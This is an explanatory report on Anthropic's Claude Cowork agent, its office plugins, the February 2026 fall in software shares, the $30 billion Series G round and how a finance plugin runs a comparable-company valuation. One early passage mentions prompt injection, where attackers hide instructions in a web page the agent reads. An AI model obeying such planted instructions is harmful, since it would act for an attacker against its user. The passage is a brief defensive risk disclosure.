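# Anthropic's enterprise expansion and its $380 billion funding round in February 2026

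## Anthropic, Claude Cowork and the fall in software shares

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops Claude, a family of AI models and the assistant built on them. Former researchers and executives of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Two of the founders, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, run it from San Francisco as chief executive and president. The company went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It was still private in February 2026, when it raised $30 billion from investors and, on 24 February, launched ten tools for office work. An earlier set of tools, released on 30 January, had helped set off a steep fall in software companies' shares.

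Anthropic sells mainly to other companies. Dario Amodei told CNBC that business customers accounted for about 80% of its business in early 2026, according to ARY News in *Claude Opus 4.6 debuts as Anthropic targets 'vibe working' shift*. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, many of whom first came for tools for programmers, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*.

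The size of the business is harder to state, because it was growing so quickly. Press reports usually give run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, whatever it earned in the eleven months before. Anthropic's run rate had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Its actual revenue for 2025 was about half that, at nearly $4.6 billion, a figure cited by Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*

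### From Claude Code to Cowork

Claude Code, the product that led to Cowork, is an AI agent that writes and changes software. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks of several steps with software tools. Claude Code became generally available in May 2025. Six months later, Anthropic said the product had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue, as Campus Technology noted in *Anthropic's New AI Model Targets Coding, Enterprise Work* (2026). This figure is also a run rate, although some later accounts shortened it to "$1 billion in revenue".

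Anthropic had expected programmers to use Claude Code for coding, and they did, but they then "quickly began using it for almost everything else", according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) explained in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* that Claude Code can help with any computer task that can be done by running code or typing commands, which covers nearly everything for a user who knows how. Most office workers do not know how, and the name and the programmer's interface put them off.

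Anthropic responded with Cowork, which runs on the same foundations as Claude Code but has a simpler interface. Anthropic released it on 12 January 2026 as a research preview, an early version that customers can use while the company is still testing and changing it. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the team had built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code itself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*).

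A Cowork user gives Claude access to a folder on their computer and sets it a task, such as turning receipt screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. Claude makes a plan and works through it, reading, editing and creating files in the folder and reporting its progress. The user can queue more tasks in the meantime. Claude can also use connectors, which let it read from, and sometimes act in, other programs or data services.

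Anthropic listed two risks of this access at launch. Claude can delete files if it misreads an instruction, and attackers can hide their own instructions in a web page that Claude reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Claude asks for permission before significant actions and cannot open folders that the user has not shared, but Anthropic said the industry was still working on agent security.

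At first only subscribers to the Max plan, at $100 or $200 a month, could use Cowork, and only on Apple computers. Anthropic opened it to the $20 Pro plan on 16 January, to its Team and Enterprise plans for organisations on 23 January, and to Windows users on 10 February. The plugins date from 30 January, which some reports mistakenly give as the date of Cowork itself.

### The eleven plugins

A plugin is a package of instructions, commands and data links that fits Claude to one job or department. It can hold several kinds of component:

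- skills, which are written procedures that Claude follows for one kind of task
- connectors to the programs where the relevant data sits
- slash commands, short typed commands that start a set routine
- sub-agents, to which Claude hands parts of a job

All of these are ordinary files, so a company can open a plugin and rewrite it. Axios reported in *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* that users could do this in plain language, without coding. A sales plugin, for example, might connect Claude to a firm's customer records, describe how the firm prefers to approach prospects, and add a command for researching them.

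On 30 January, Anthropic released eleven open-source plugins that its own staff had built and used. Anthropic's *Personalizzare Cowork con i plugin*, an Italian-titled version of the announcement, lists plugins for productivity, enterprise search, sales, finance, data, legal work, marketing, customer support, product management, biology research, and making other plugins. The plugins were initially stored on each user's machine. Anthropic promised tools for sharing and managing them across an organisation in the following weeks.

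The legal plugin drew by far the most attention. It reviews contracts, tracks compliance and sorts non-disclosure agreements. It was technically modest. Damien Behan, innovation and technology director at the law firm Brodies, told Goodman in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* that it was "effectively a set of prompts" that lawyers could use with any large language model. He thought the new part was that Cowork could apply those prompts to files on a lawyer's own computer and connect to the firm's other systems. Anthropic warned on the plugin's page that licensed attorneys should review everything it produced.

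### The falls from 3 February

The plugins came out on a Friday. The heavy selling came the following Tuesday, 3 February, and it began in Europe before the American market opened. Traders pointed to Anthropic's website as the reason, according to Easton, Ren and Reinicke, in *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software, financial services*. The companies that fell furthest sold information and software to lawyers:

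| Company | Business | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | almost 20% |
| Thomson Reuters | Westlaw legal database, Reuters news agency | almost 16% |
| RELX | LexisNexis legal database | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and professional information | 13% |

It was Thomson Reuters' largest one-day fall on record. Some reports put it at 18%, but that figure comes from the middle of the trading day, when The Star's *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* reported a fall of nearly 18%.

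The selling soon spread to companies with no legal business. London Stock Exchange Group, a large seller of financial data, lost almost 13% on the Tuesday. Investment firms that lend heavily to software companies also fell, including Ares Management (10.2%), Blue Owl Capital (9.8%) and KKR (9.7%), according to Reuters' *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026). On Wednesday the Japanese firms NEC, Nomura Research and Fujitsu fell 8% to 11%, and Indian IT exporters also fell sharply.

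On Thursday 5 February Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a test version, it could take in up to one million tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, compared with 200,000 for earlier Opus models. Claude Code users could now have several agents work on parts of one project at once, and a new add-on let Claude build slides inside Microsoft PowerPoint. Anthropic also promoted the model for financial research. Shares in FactSet, which sells financial data, dropped 10%, and Nolan reported sharp declines at S&P Global, Moody's and Nasdaq. OpenAI released a new coding model the same day, so Anthropic was not the only source of pressure on software shares. Software shares recovered about 2% on Friday, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026).

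### Why a small product had a large effect

Investors worried more about what might follow the legal plugin than about the plugin itself, which few thought could displace Westlaw. Anthropic's coding tools had changed how programmers worked within about a year, and the plugins suggested that other professions could be next. In a note quoted in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026), KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader named sales, marketing and finance as candidates.

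Anthropic's position in the industry added to the concern. Start-ups such as Harvey and Legora had been selling AI tools to lawyers for some time, but they ran on models from Anthropic and other developers. Now Anthropic was selling directly to the start-ups' customers. The plugin also threatened Thomson Reuters' software for automating legal work, which the company was counting on for growth more than its database, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*.

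Another worry concerned per-seat pricing, under which many software companies charge by the number of people who use their software. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the asset manager Schroders, argued that AI tools threaten this model because they let businesses do more with fewer staff, as ITPro reported in *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. On this argument, a software company could keep all its customers and still lose revenue, since each would need fewer seats.

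None of this had yet appeared in company accounts. Ford and Reinicke noted that Salesforce and ServiceNow, two of the largest sellers of business software, had neither missed their earnings targets nor told investors that they were losing customers to AI. On 5 February, Thomson Reuters reported quarterly results largely in line with forecasts and raised its dividend, but its shares fell another 5.6%. Ben Snider, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, told Singh and Ahmed of Reuters that good near-term results would in many cases be "insufficient to disprove the long-term downside risk". The falls therefore reflected investors' fears about later years and are little evidence of what customers were doing in February.

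### How much value was lost

Reports of the total loss range from $285 billion to about $2 trillion, mostly because they cover different numbers of days and different groups of shares. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) gives a figure of $830 billion, which its headline rounds up. The largest figure is a JPMorgan estimate quoted by Edwards (2026) in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull*.

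| Loss | Period | Shares counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | 3 February only | Software, financial services and asset management | Easton and colleagues |
| About $830 billion | 28 January to 4 February | S&P 500 software and services index | Reuters |
| About $1 trillion | 28 January to 5 February | S&P 500 software and services index | Singh and Ahmed |
| Almost $1 trillion | Seven days to about 4 February | Holdings of an iShares software fund | Ford and Reinicke |
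| About $2 trillion | From the peak, over 12 months | Software companies in the S&P 500 | Edwards |

The second and third figures measure the same index one trading day apart. They differ because the index fell 4.6% on 5 February.

Several reports give the wrong period for a loss. Fortune (2026) reported that $1 trillion was lost in a single day, but Bloomberg's figure covered seven days. Edwards wrote that the $2 trillion had disappeared "last week", although the JPMorgan note he quoted gave it as the loss since the peak. Goodman described the $285 billion as a loss over five trading days among legal publishers and related companies, but it was a one-day loss across three much larger sectors.

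The timing also limits how much of the loss can be attributed to Anthropic, because the $830 billion and $1 trillion figures both count from 28 January, two days before Anthropic released the plugins. Software shares had been falling for months. By 4 February the S&P index was 26% below its October peak, and the iShares fund had lost 15% in January alone, its worst month since 2008. Other products had also hurt particular groups of shares. Video-game shares, for example, fell in late January after Alphabet began to release Project Genie, which generates virtual worlds from text or image prompts.

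The trading on 3 February is the best evidence that the plugins themselves moved prices. The S&P software index fell nearly 4% that day, while the legal publishers, whose work most resembled what the new plugin did, fell three or four times as far. Of the totals, only the $285 billion is confined to that day, and even that figure includes shares that were falling for other reasons.

Investors backed Anthropic despite the slump in software shares. On 12 February, a week after releasing Opus 4.6, the company announced its $30 billion funding round at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. That figure includes the money raised, so investors valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the round.

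## The $30 billion Series G round

Start-ups label their funding rounds by letter, and the February round was Anthropic's Series G. Anthropic (2026) announced that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and Coatue Management, an American investment firm, led the round. Lead investors usually negotiate the price that the other investors pay. D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, co-led the round. According to The Stack's *Anthropic raises $30bn at $380bn valuation*, only one private round had been larger, the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2025.

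Anthropic named thirty other significant investors. They included venture capital firms, which specialise in young companies (Sequoia Capital, Accel), private equity firms (Blackstone, TPG), hedge funds (Appaloosa, D1), state funds from Qatar and Singapore, and investment arms of Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. Fidelity and Baillie Gifford, which mostly buy shares on stock exchanges, also took part. Anthropic said it would spend the money on research, product development and infrastructure, but did not say how much would go to each.

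In November 2025, Microsoft announced plans to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion, as Fintech News noted. Anthropic said that the $30 billion Series G included "a portion" of this money but didn't give an amount. Since the two companies had planned to invest at most $15 billion in total, the portion must be less than half of the round.

### How the round grew

The first reports described a much smaller deal. On 7 January, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic was in talks to raise $10 billion, with GIC and Coatue planning to lead. Fintech News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic had already signed a term sheet, which sets out a deal's main terms.

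By 27 January the target had doubled to about $20 billion, and Anthropic was ready to secure the first $10 billion to $15 billion that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Set to Raise About $20B in Fundraising Deal* (2026). Investors had asked for five to six times as much as Anthropic first offered, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Particle's *Anthropic Closes $10–15 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation*. On 6 February, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's more than $20 billion funding to close* put the likely total above $20 billion, with more than $1 billion each from GIC, Coatue and ICONIQ. On 10 February, two days before the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) still gave the expected total as "more than $20 billion" and reported that MGX was negotiating to add hundreds of millions.

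Every report in these five weeks gave the same valuation as the final deal, $350 billion before the new money. Investors had therefore settled on that price before Anthropic's release of Cowork on 12 January, the plugins of 30 January and the share falls of 3 February, so the public's reaction to these events did not persuade them to pay it.

There is little sign that the falls drew more money into the round at the old price, though they may have. The target doubled a week before the heavy selling began, and the reported total hardly changed in the week after. The final increase, from over $20 billion to $30 billion, may partly reflect a change in what people were counting. In January, The Decoder's *Claude creator Anthropic reportedly hits $350 billion valuation* described the new capital as additional to the Microsoft and Nvidia money, but the final total included some of that money.

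### The price compared with revenue

The new investors paid $30 billion for about 7.9% of Anthropic, valuing the company at $380 billion. Anthropic had no profits to compare with that valuation, so the usual comparison was with its run-rate revenue. The valuation was about 27 times the $14 billion run-rate revenue that Anthropic reported.

In its previous round, the Series F in September 2025, Anthropic raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion. The company said at the time that its run-rate revenue had been "over $5 billion" in August, so the round valued it at up to 37 times run-rate revenue. On the face of it, Series G investors paid a lower multiple.

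Most of that difference comes from the delay between agreeing the price and announcing the deal. According to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026), Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. If the company had closed the $10 billion round it was discussing in early January, investors would have paid about 40 times run-rate revenue, slightly more than in Series F. The run rate then grew by more than half in about six weeks, while the price stayed the same.

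| | Series F, September 2025 | Series G as first reported, January 2026 | Series G as announced, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $13 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Value before the new money | $170 billion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $183 billion | $360 billion | $380 billion |
| Run-rate revenue | Over $5 billion | About $9 billion | $14 billion |
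| Valuation divided by run rate | Up to 37 | About 40 | About 27 |
| Share of the company sold | 7.1% | 2.8% | 7.9% |

Earlier investors gained less than the rise in Anthropic's valuation suggests. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a record of the company's funding rounds, lists most Series G shares at $259.14 and most Series F shares at $140.97, so a Series F investor was up 84% on paper after five months. The valuation rose 108% over the same period, but part of that increase was the new investors' money, and the company had also issued more shares.

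About $779 million of the $30 billion was for shares at lower prices, some at $233.22 and some at $20.93. The $20.93 price also appears in Forge's records for Series E and Series F, so these shares probably come from older agreements that let investors convert a loan into shares on fixed terms. The lower-priced shares make the 7.9% figure slightly too low. Dividing $380 billion by the main share price gives about 1.47 billion shares in the whole company. Series G buyers received 128 million of them, or about 8.7%.

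### Anthropic's evidence of demand

Anthropic supported the valuation mainly with figures about growth. It said that run-rate revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. It also gave several measures of how much its customers were buying:

- More than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier.
- The number spending over $100,000 a year had grown sevenfold in twelve months.
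- Eight of the ten largest American companies, as ranked by the magazine Fortune, were customers.
- Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion in run-rate revenue, more than double its level at the start of the year.

The Claude Code figure is the most informative because it measures revenue and can be tracked over time. The product's run rate had grown about fivefold since Series F, less than six months earlier, when it was over $500 million. It had reached $1 billion in November. Businesses accounted for more than half of the product's revenue, and their subscriptions had quadrupled since the start of January. Anthropic also cited an estimate that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, a site where many programmers store their code, which was double the share a month earlier.

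The customer counts are harder to interpret. Five hundred customers at $1 million each would bring in $500 million, less than 4% of the run rate. Many presumably spent far more, but Anthropic did not say how much of its revenue came from them. It also did not say what the eight giant companies were buying. A company would count as a customer whether it was running a small trial in one department or had given Claude to its whole staff.

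Anthropic gave no revenue figure for the plugins or for Cowork, which was a month old. It published sales for only one type of work, coding. The announcement was therefore good evidence that companies would pay for an AI agent for programmers, but it did not show whether accountants or lawyers would use one as heavily.

### The limits of run-rate revenue

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscriptions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. The February valuation was about 83 times Anthropic's actual 2025 revenue, three times the multiple based on the run rate.

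For a company growing this fast, the run rate can be the more realistic of the two figures. A run rate of $14 billion implies $3.5 billion a quarter, and Anthropic's accounts later showed revenue of $4.731 billion for the first quarter of 2026 (Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). But if sales began to fall, the run rate would overstate future revenue. Anthropic charges for much of its service by usage, so customers can pay less by using Claude less, without cancelling anything.

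Sales through cloud providers complicate the figure further. Many companies buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep part of the payment. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), if a customer spends $100 this way, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, a method called gross booking. OpenAI uses net booking for sales of its models through Microsoft's cloud, so it reports only the share it keeps, about 20 cents of each dollar.

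American accounting rules allow both methods. The choice depends on whether a company is the principal in the sale, which controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, or only an agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the test has much to do with who controls the client relationship. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and the cloud providers as its sales channels. OpenAI regards Microsoft as the principal for sales through Microsoft's cloud.

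The difference is large enough to distort comparisons between the two companies. Semafor reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue would be up to $8 billion higher if it counted these sales in full. According to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic in an internal memo of inflating its run rate through its arrangements with Amazon and Google. Dresser works for a competitor and was not a neutral judge, and Morningstar thought OpenAI's own measure also fell short of what a public company would have to report.

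Gross booking affects the multiple of 27 more than it affects judgments of Anthropic's growth, because the company counted its sales the same way throughout. An investor who valued only the money Anthropic kept would use a smaller revenue figure and get a higher multiple. Outsiders could not work out how much higher, because the February announcement did not include the amount sold through cloud providers or the size of their cut. The cut would not show up in Anthropic's gross margin either, since the company records it as a sales and marketing cost, and gross margin deducts only the direct cost of providing the service.

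### The investors' case

The lead investors based their case on how fast Anthropic had grown. In *Our Partnership with Anthropic*, Laffont, Swisher and colleagues at Coatue compared the company with the largest cloud providers when each had about $14 billion in run-rate revenue. The cloud providers were then multiplying their revenue by an average of 1.6 a year, while Anthropic had multiplied its revenue by about 14. Anthropic had also reached that size in less than a third of the time.

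When a company grows that quickly, a high price can soon look ordinary. If Anthropic's run-rate revenue tripled to $42 billion, a $380 billion valuation would be only about nine times that revenue. An investor in February had to believe only that the company would keep growing quickly for another year or two and that the revenue would eventually become profitable, not that the company would grow 14-fold again.

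Coatue gave two reasons to expect this. Anthropic was using its coding models to build its next models and products, which should help it keep its lead. Coding also gave the company a way into other office work. As examples, Laffont and colleagues cited the insurer AIG, which used Claude to automate underwriting, and Coatue itself, which used it to compile research reports and come up with investment ideas. They also argued that a handful of companies produce most of the gains in each era of technology, and thought Anthropic could be one of the few worth $1 trillion or more.

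ICONIQ linked the investment directly to Cowork. Claude Code had reached its $2.5 billion run rate within nine months of launch, and ICONIQ's *Deepening our Partnership with Anthropic* presented Cowork as an attempt to repeat that success across the enterprise. Cowork had almost no record, and the investors had much better evidence for the first part of their argument, about programmers.

GIC, Coatue and ICONIQ had all invested in Series F, and GIC (2026) described its new stake as building on that investment. All three had seen more of the business than an outsider could and were willing to put in more money. A higher price also made the shares they already owned more valuable, and Coatue acknowledged the conflict of interest in its disclosures.

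### Computing costs and circular deals

Bowden (2026), in *Anthropic Bags $30B Funding Round at $380B Valuation*, noted on the day of the announcement that Anthropic had yet to make a profit. The Decoder had reported in January that the company did not expect to break even until 2028. Fernholz (2026), in *Anthropic closes in on $20B round*, wrote that although Anthropic had raised $13 billion only five months earlier, competition and the price of computing power made it eager to raise more as fast as it could.

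In its November deal with Microsoft and Nvidia, Anthropic had already committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity, as much as it raised in Series G, from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which would run on Nvidia's chips (Anthropic, 2025). By June, Patience cited estimates of $80 billion in cloud costs through 2029 and a gross margin of roughly 50%, which would leave about half of each dollar of revenue to pay for research, staff and other expenses.

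The Microsoft and Nvidia deal raised a second doubt, because the money moved in a circle. The two suppliers would invest in Anthropic, Anthropic would pay Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft would need Nvidia's chips to provide it. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) reported that such arrangements had "raised eyebrows". A supplier that gets its money back as sales has a reason to invest at a price other investors would refuse, so its investment is weaker evidence of what the shares are worth.

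This objection is weaker for Series G as a whole. GIC and Coatue, which led the round, do not sell computing power, and the suppliers provided less than half of the money. Anthropic had also promised to spend twice as much on Azure as Microsoft and Nvidia together had promised to invest, so it would need other funds to pay the bill.

The concern about costs has lasted longer. Anthropic has to commit to computing capacity years ahead, while its customers can leave at any time, so if demand slowed, revenue would fall well before costs did. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, was still pointing to this mismatch when the company published its accounts in October.

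### Why Anthropic's price held while software shares fell

The expectation that AI agents will take over a large part of office work can explain both the $380 billion valuation and the selling of software shares. If they do, companies will pay Anthropic for some of what they now get from software suppliers and their own staff. An investor who believes this has reason to want to own Anthropic and to be wary of businesses that charge for each human user. Some firms were active in both markets, since fund managers such as Fidelity and BlackRock hold shares in most large listed companies.

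Anthropic's valuation, however, had risen by only $197 billion since September, including the $30 billion of new money, while the S&P software index lost about $830 billion in a single week. Even if all of Anthropic's gain had come at the expense of software companies, it would account for less than a quarter of that loss. Public investors either expected the rest to go elsewhere, such as to other AI developers or to customers through lower prices, or sold because they were generally alarmed.

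The way each market sets prices also helps explain the contrast. Software shares trade every day, and their prices reflect the views of pessimists, who can sell the shares or bet against them. Anthropic negotiated its February price in early January, and investors who thought it too high could only decline to take part. The company had offers for several times the amount on sale and did not need to persuade them, so its valuation reflects what willing buyers would pay.

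The private buyers also had some protection if they were wrong. Forge lists their shares as preferred stock with a liquidation preference of one times the purchase price. If another company bought Anthropic at a low price, these investors could claim their original money before ordinary shareholders received anything. In a sale at $100 billion, for example, the Series G investors could take back about $30 billion instead of the $7.9 billion their 7.9% stake would otherwise be worth. People who bought shares in Salesforce or Thomson Reuters on the stock exchange had no such protection. It normally ends when a company goes public and its preferred shares become ordinary ones, so it covered the Series G investors while Anthropic still had to show that office workers wanted its agents as much as programmers did.

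## The ten plugins and office tools launched on 24 February

Twelve days after announcing its funding round, Anthropic launched a second set of Cowork plugins at an event called "The Briefing: Enterprise Agents". It had planned to hold the event in New York but moved it online because of the weather there, according to Anthropic's *The Briefing* (2026). The company wanted senior executives to attend, such as chief information officers and heads of analytics and legal departments.

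Anthropic livestreamed the keynote, scheduled for an hour, at 9:30 am New York time. It also offered two other sessions. One covered how early customers had set up Cowork and its plugins, and ended with an interview with Seth Hain, a senior executive at the medical-records company Epic. In the other, the heads of Anthropic's finance, legal, sales and product teams demonstrated how their staff used the plugins.

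Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of the Americas, opened the keynote by conceding that the excitement about AI agents in 2025 had been "mostly premature", VentureBeat reported. Many companies had run pilot projects that never reached everyday use. Jensen blamed their approach, and argued that Cowork would do for other office workers in 2026 what Claude Code had done for programmers. Scott White, head of product for Claude Enterprise, presented the new features. The programme also included customer stories from Spotify, Novo Nordisk and Salesforce, and a panel of executives from Thomson Reuters, the New York Stock Exchange and Epic.

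Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported that about half of American jobs now had at least a quarter of their tasks appear in the company's Claude usage data, up from about a third a year earlier. A task can appear in the data even if most people in that job don't use Claude for it, so the figure measures the range of work people try with Claude, not how many workers depend on it.

### The ten plugins

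Five of the ten new plugins were for finance, four were for departments that most large companies have, and one was for keeping a company's writing consistent. The table follows Anthropic's descriptions, which Kostov (2026) copied into *Cowork and plugins for teams across the enterprise* for a forum of British investment professionals.

| Plugin | Work it helps with |
|---|---|
| Human resources (HR) | Offer letters, plans for new starters, performance reviews, pay analysis |
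| Design | Critiques of designs, wording for buttons and menus, accessibility checks, plans for user research |
| Engineering | Summaries for daily team meetings, responses to outages, release checklists, reports on what went wrong |
| Operations | Process documents, supplier evaluations, change requests, step-by-step guides to routine procedures |
| Brand voice | Style guidelines drawn from a company's documents, marketing and conversations |
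| Financial analysis | Market and competitor research, financial models, PowerPoint templates and checks |
| Investment banking | Reviews of deal documents, comparisons of similar companies, pitch materials |
| Equity research | Transcripts of earnings calls, updates to financial models, research notes |
| Private equity | Finding and investigating possible acquisitions, modelling scenarios, scoring deals against a firm's criteria |
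| Wealth management | Portfolio reviews, tax exposure, drift from a client's intended mix of investments, rebalancing |

Some reports treated two of the plugins as one. *Anthropic Expands Software Disruption with 10 New Agentic AI Tools* (Dastin and Seetharaman, 2026) gave "making new-hire materials reflect a brand's tone and policies" as an example of HR work. The HR plugin drafts the materials, but the brand-voice plugin, from a different developer, the consultancy Tribe AI, matches them to a company's tone. A company could use both to get the result Reuters described.

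According to Tribe AI's *Your brand at scale*, the brand-voice plugin has Claude search a company's files, messages and sales calls for examples of how its staff write and speak. Claude then writes guidelines from these examples, including a list of what the company is and is not, and applies the guidelines to new emails, proposals and web pages. At launch the plugin worked only for individual users, so two colleagues could end up with different guidelines for the same brand, which is the problem the plugin was meant to solve. Tribe AI promised a version for whole teams.

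The new financial analysis plugin is for people who value companies and advise on deals. It is also easy to confuse with the finance plugin of 30 January, which is for accountants. Anthropic describes the January plugin as a tool for closing a company's books: preparing journal entries, reconciling balances, producing income statements and testing financial controls.

Other companies built plugins outside the ten. *Anthropic boosts Claude Cowork with new plugins, admin tools* (Tarre, 2026) lists Salesforce (for its messaging service Slack), the financial data suppliers LSEG and S&P Global, and the sales software companies Apollo and Common Room. LSEG, the London Stock Exchange Group, was among the companies whose shares were sold off on 3 February. Dastin and Seetharaman reported that Anthropic had developed its new plugins jointly with partners including LSEG and FactSet, which makes it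 less clear who built which plugins. In Anthropic's documentation, the five finance plugins are Anthropic's own, LSEG and S&P Global have separate plugins, and FactSet supplies data through a connector.

### How a plugin works

A plugin's manifest file records its name, version and contents, according to Anthropic's *Plugins overview*. The skills are written in Markdown, a plain-text format, so a bank can change the order of its reports by editing the paragraph that describes it.

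Each skill has a short description of when Claude should use it. Pace's *Human Resources*, a copy of the HR plugin's page, lists nine skills, with sample requests for some of them. The pay-analysis skill, for example, applies when a user asks "what should we pay" someone in a given role, or uploads pay data to look for outliers. Users can make a request in ordinary words and let Claude choose the skill, or choose it themselves by typing a slash command.

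Claude then follows the written procedure. *Brand voice enforcement*, on skills.sh, reproduces the text of one brand-voice skill, in which Claude looks for the company's guidelines in several places, including the user's working folder. If it finds none, it must stop and offer the user three choices: search the company's systems for brand materials, generate guidelines from documents or transcripts, or supply existing guidelines directly. A manager might write a similar procedure for a new employee, including when to ask for help.

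When a step needs outside data, Claude uses a connector. Connectors are built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how programs offer data and actions to an AI model. In Cowork, Claude's requests to a connector go through Anthropic's cloud, not the customer's internal network, according to Anthropic's *Use plugins in Claude*. A company that wants to connect its own database must therefore make the database's server reachable over the public internet.

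On a larger job, sub-agents can run at the same time, so one can research competitors while another drafts the proposal. Cowork works inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's real one, and saves the finished files in the user's folder.

The finance plugins have an extra layer. The financial analysis plugin is the core of the set, and Anthropic's *Install financial services plugins for Cowork* tells users to install it first, because it contains the data connectors and shared tools that the other four use. The others add procedures for particular jobs:

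- Investment banking covers documents for selling a company, lists of possible buyers and models of a merger.
- Equity research covers reports on a company's latest earnings and first reports on companies new to the analyst.
- Private equity covers memos for a firm's investment committee and monitoring of companies the firm already owns.
- Wealth management covers client meetings, financial plans and sales of loss-making investments to reduce a client's tax.

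### Paying for the data

The finance plugins are free and open source for anyone with a paid Claude plan, but much of the data they rely on is not free. The core plugin has connectors to eleven suppliers: Aiera, Chronograph, Daloopa, Egnyte, FactSet, LSEG, Moody's, Morningstar, MT Newswires, PitchBook and S&P Global. Anthropic warns that any of them may require a separate subscription or access key, and leaves customers to ask each supplier for its terms. It also notes that the provider of any connected service, in finance or elsewhere, may require an account or a paid plan.

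Without a working connector, the plugin still loads and Claude can still follow its procedures, but Claude has to get the figures some other way. A firm that already pays for FactSet gains a new way to use its data, but would lose that data if it cancelled FactSet and used Claude alone. Carlos Salas, a portfolio manager, replied to Kostov's post that a Claude subscription can look cheap next to a financial data terminal, but the total cost rises quickly once a firm adds licensed data and has to connect and supervise it all.

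### An example: valuing a company

The core finance plugin has a command, `/comps`, for comparable company analysis, one of the most common jobs in finance. Analysts use this method to estimate what a company is worth from the market prices of similar companies. Anthropic had already released a skill for it in 2025, as its *Advancing Claude for Financial Services* records, and its *Claude for Financial Services Skills* shows that access was at first limited to selected users.

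A published copy of the skill, *Comparable Company Analysis*, describes the procedure in detail. Suppose an analyst wants to value Alder, a software company with $80 million in revenue over the past year. Alder, its competitors and their figures are invented.

The analyst types `/comps Alder`. Before starting, Claude should ask what the analysis is for, who will read it and whether the analyst prefers a particular format. They settle on three publicly traded competitors: Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. This choice matters more than any later calculation because the method works only if the companies are alike.

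Claude then fetches the figures. The skill's rules require it to use the connectors to S&P Global, FactSet or Daloopa if the firm has them. Otherwise, it can use a Bloomberg terminal or company filings with the American regulator. It must never use a web search as its main source, because the results may be out of date or wrong.

Next, Claude builds the Excel table, entering the raw figures in blue and citing the source of each in a comment. Everything else must be a formula, so that the results change if someone corrects an input. In this example, the main result is enterprise value (the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, minus its cash) divided by revenue.

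| Invented company | Market value of shares | Debt minus cash | Enterprise value | Revenue, past 12 months | Enterprise value ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | $900m | $100m | $1,000m | $200m | 5.0 |
| Cedar | $1,300m | −$100m | $1,200m | $300m | 4.0 |
| Dogwood | $1,500m | $300m | $1,800m | $300m | 6.0 |

The median, or middle value, is 5.0. If investors valued Alder the same way, it would be worth five times its $80 million revenue, or $400 million.

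The skill instructs Claude to stop and show the analyst its work after each of four steps: laying out the table, entering the raw figures, calculating profit margins and calculating the valuation multiples. An early mistake is easier to find at these points than in a finished spreadsheet.

Mistakes can still get through. Suppose Claude enters Birch's revenue for its last financial year, $160 million, instead of its revenue for the past twelve months. Birch's multiple rises from 5.0 to 6.25, the median becomes 6.0, and Alder's estimated value rises to $480 million, which is 20% too high. Every formula in the sheet is correct, and the new multiple is within the range the skill treats as typical, 0.5 to 20. The analyst would find the error only by reading the comment on that cell and noticing the wrong period.

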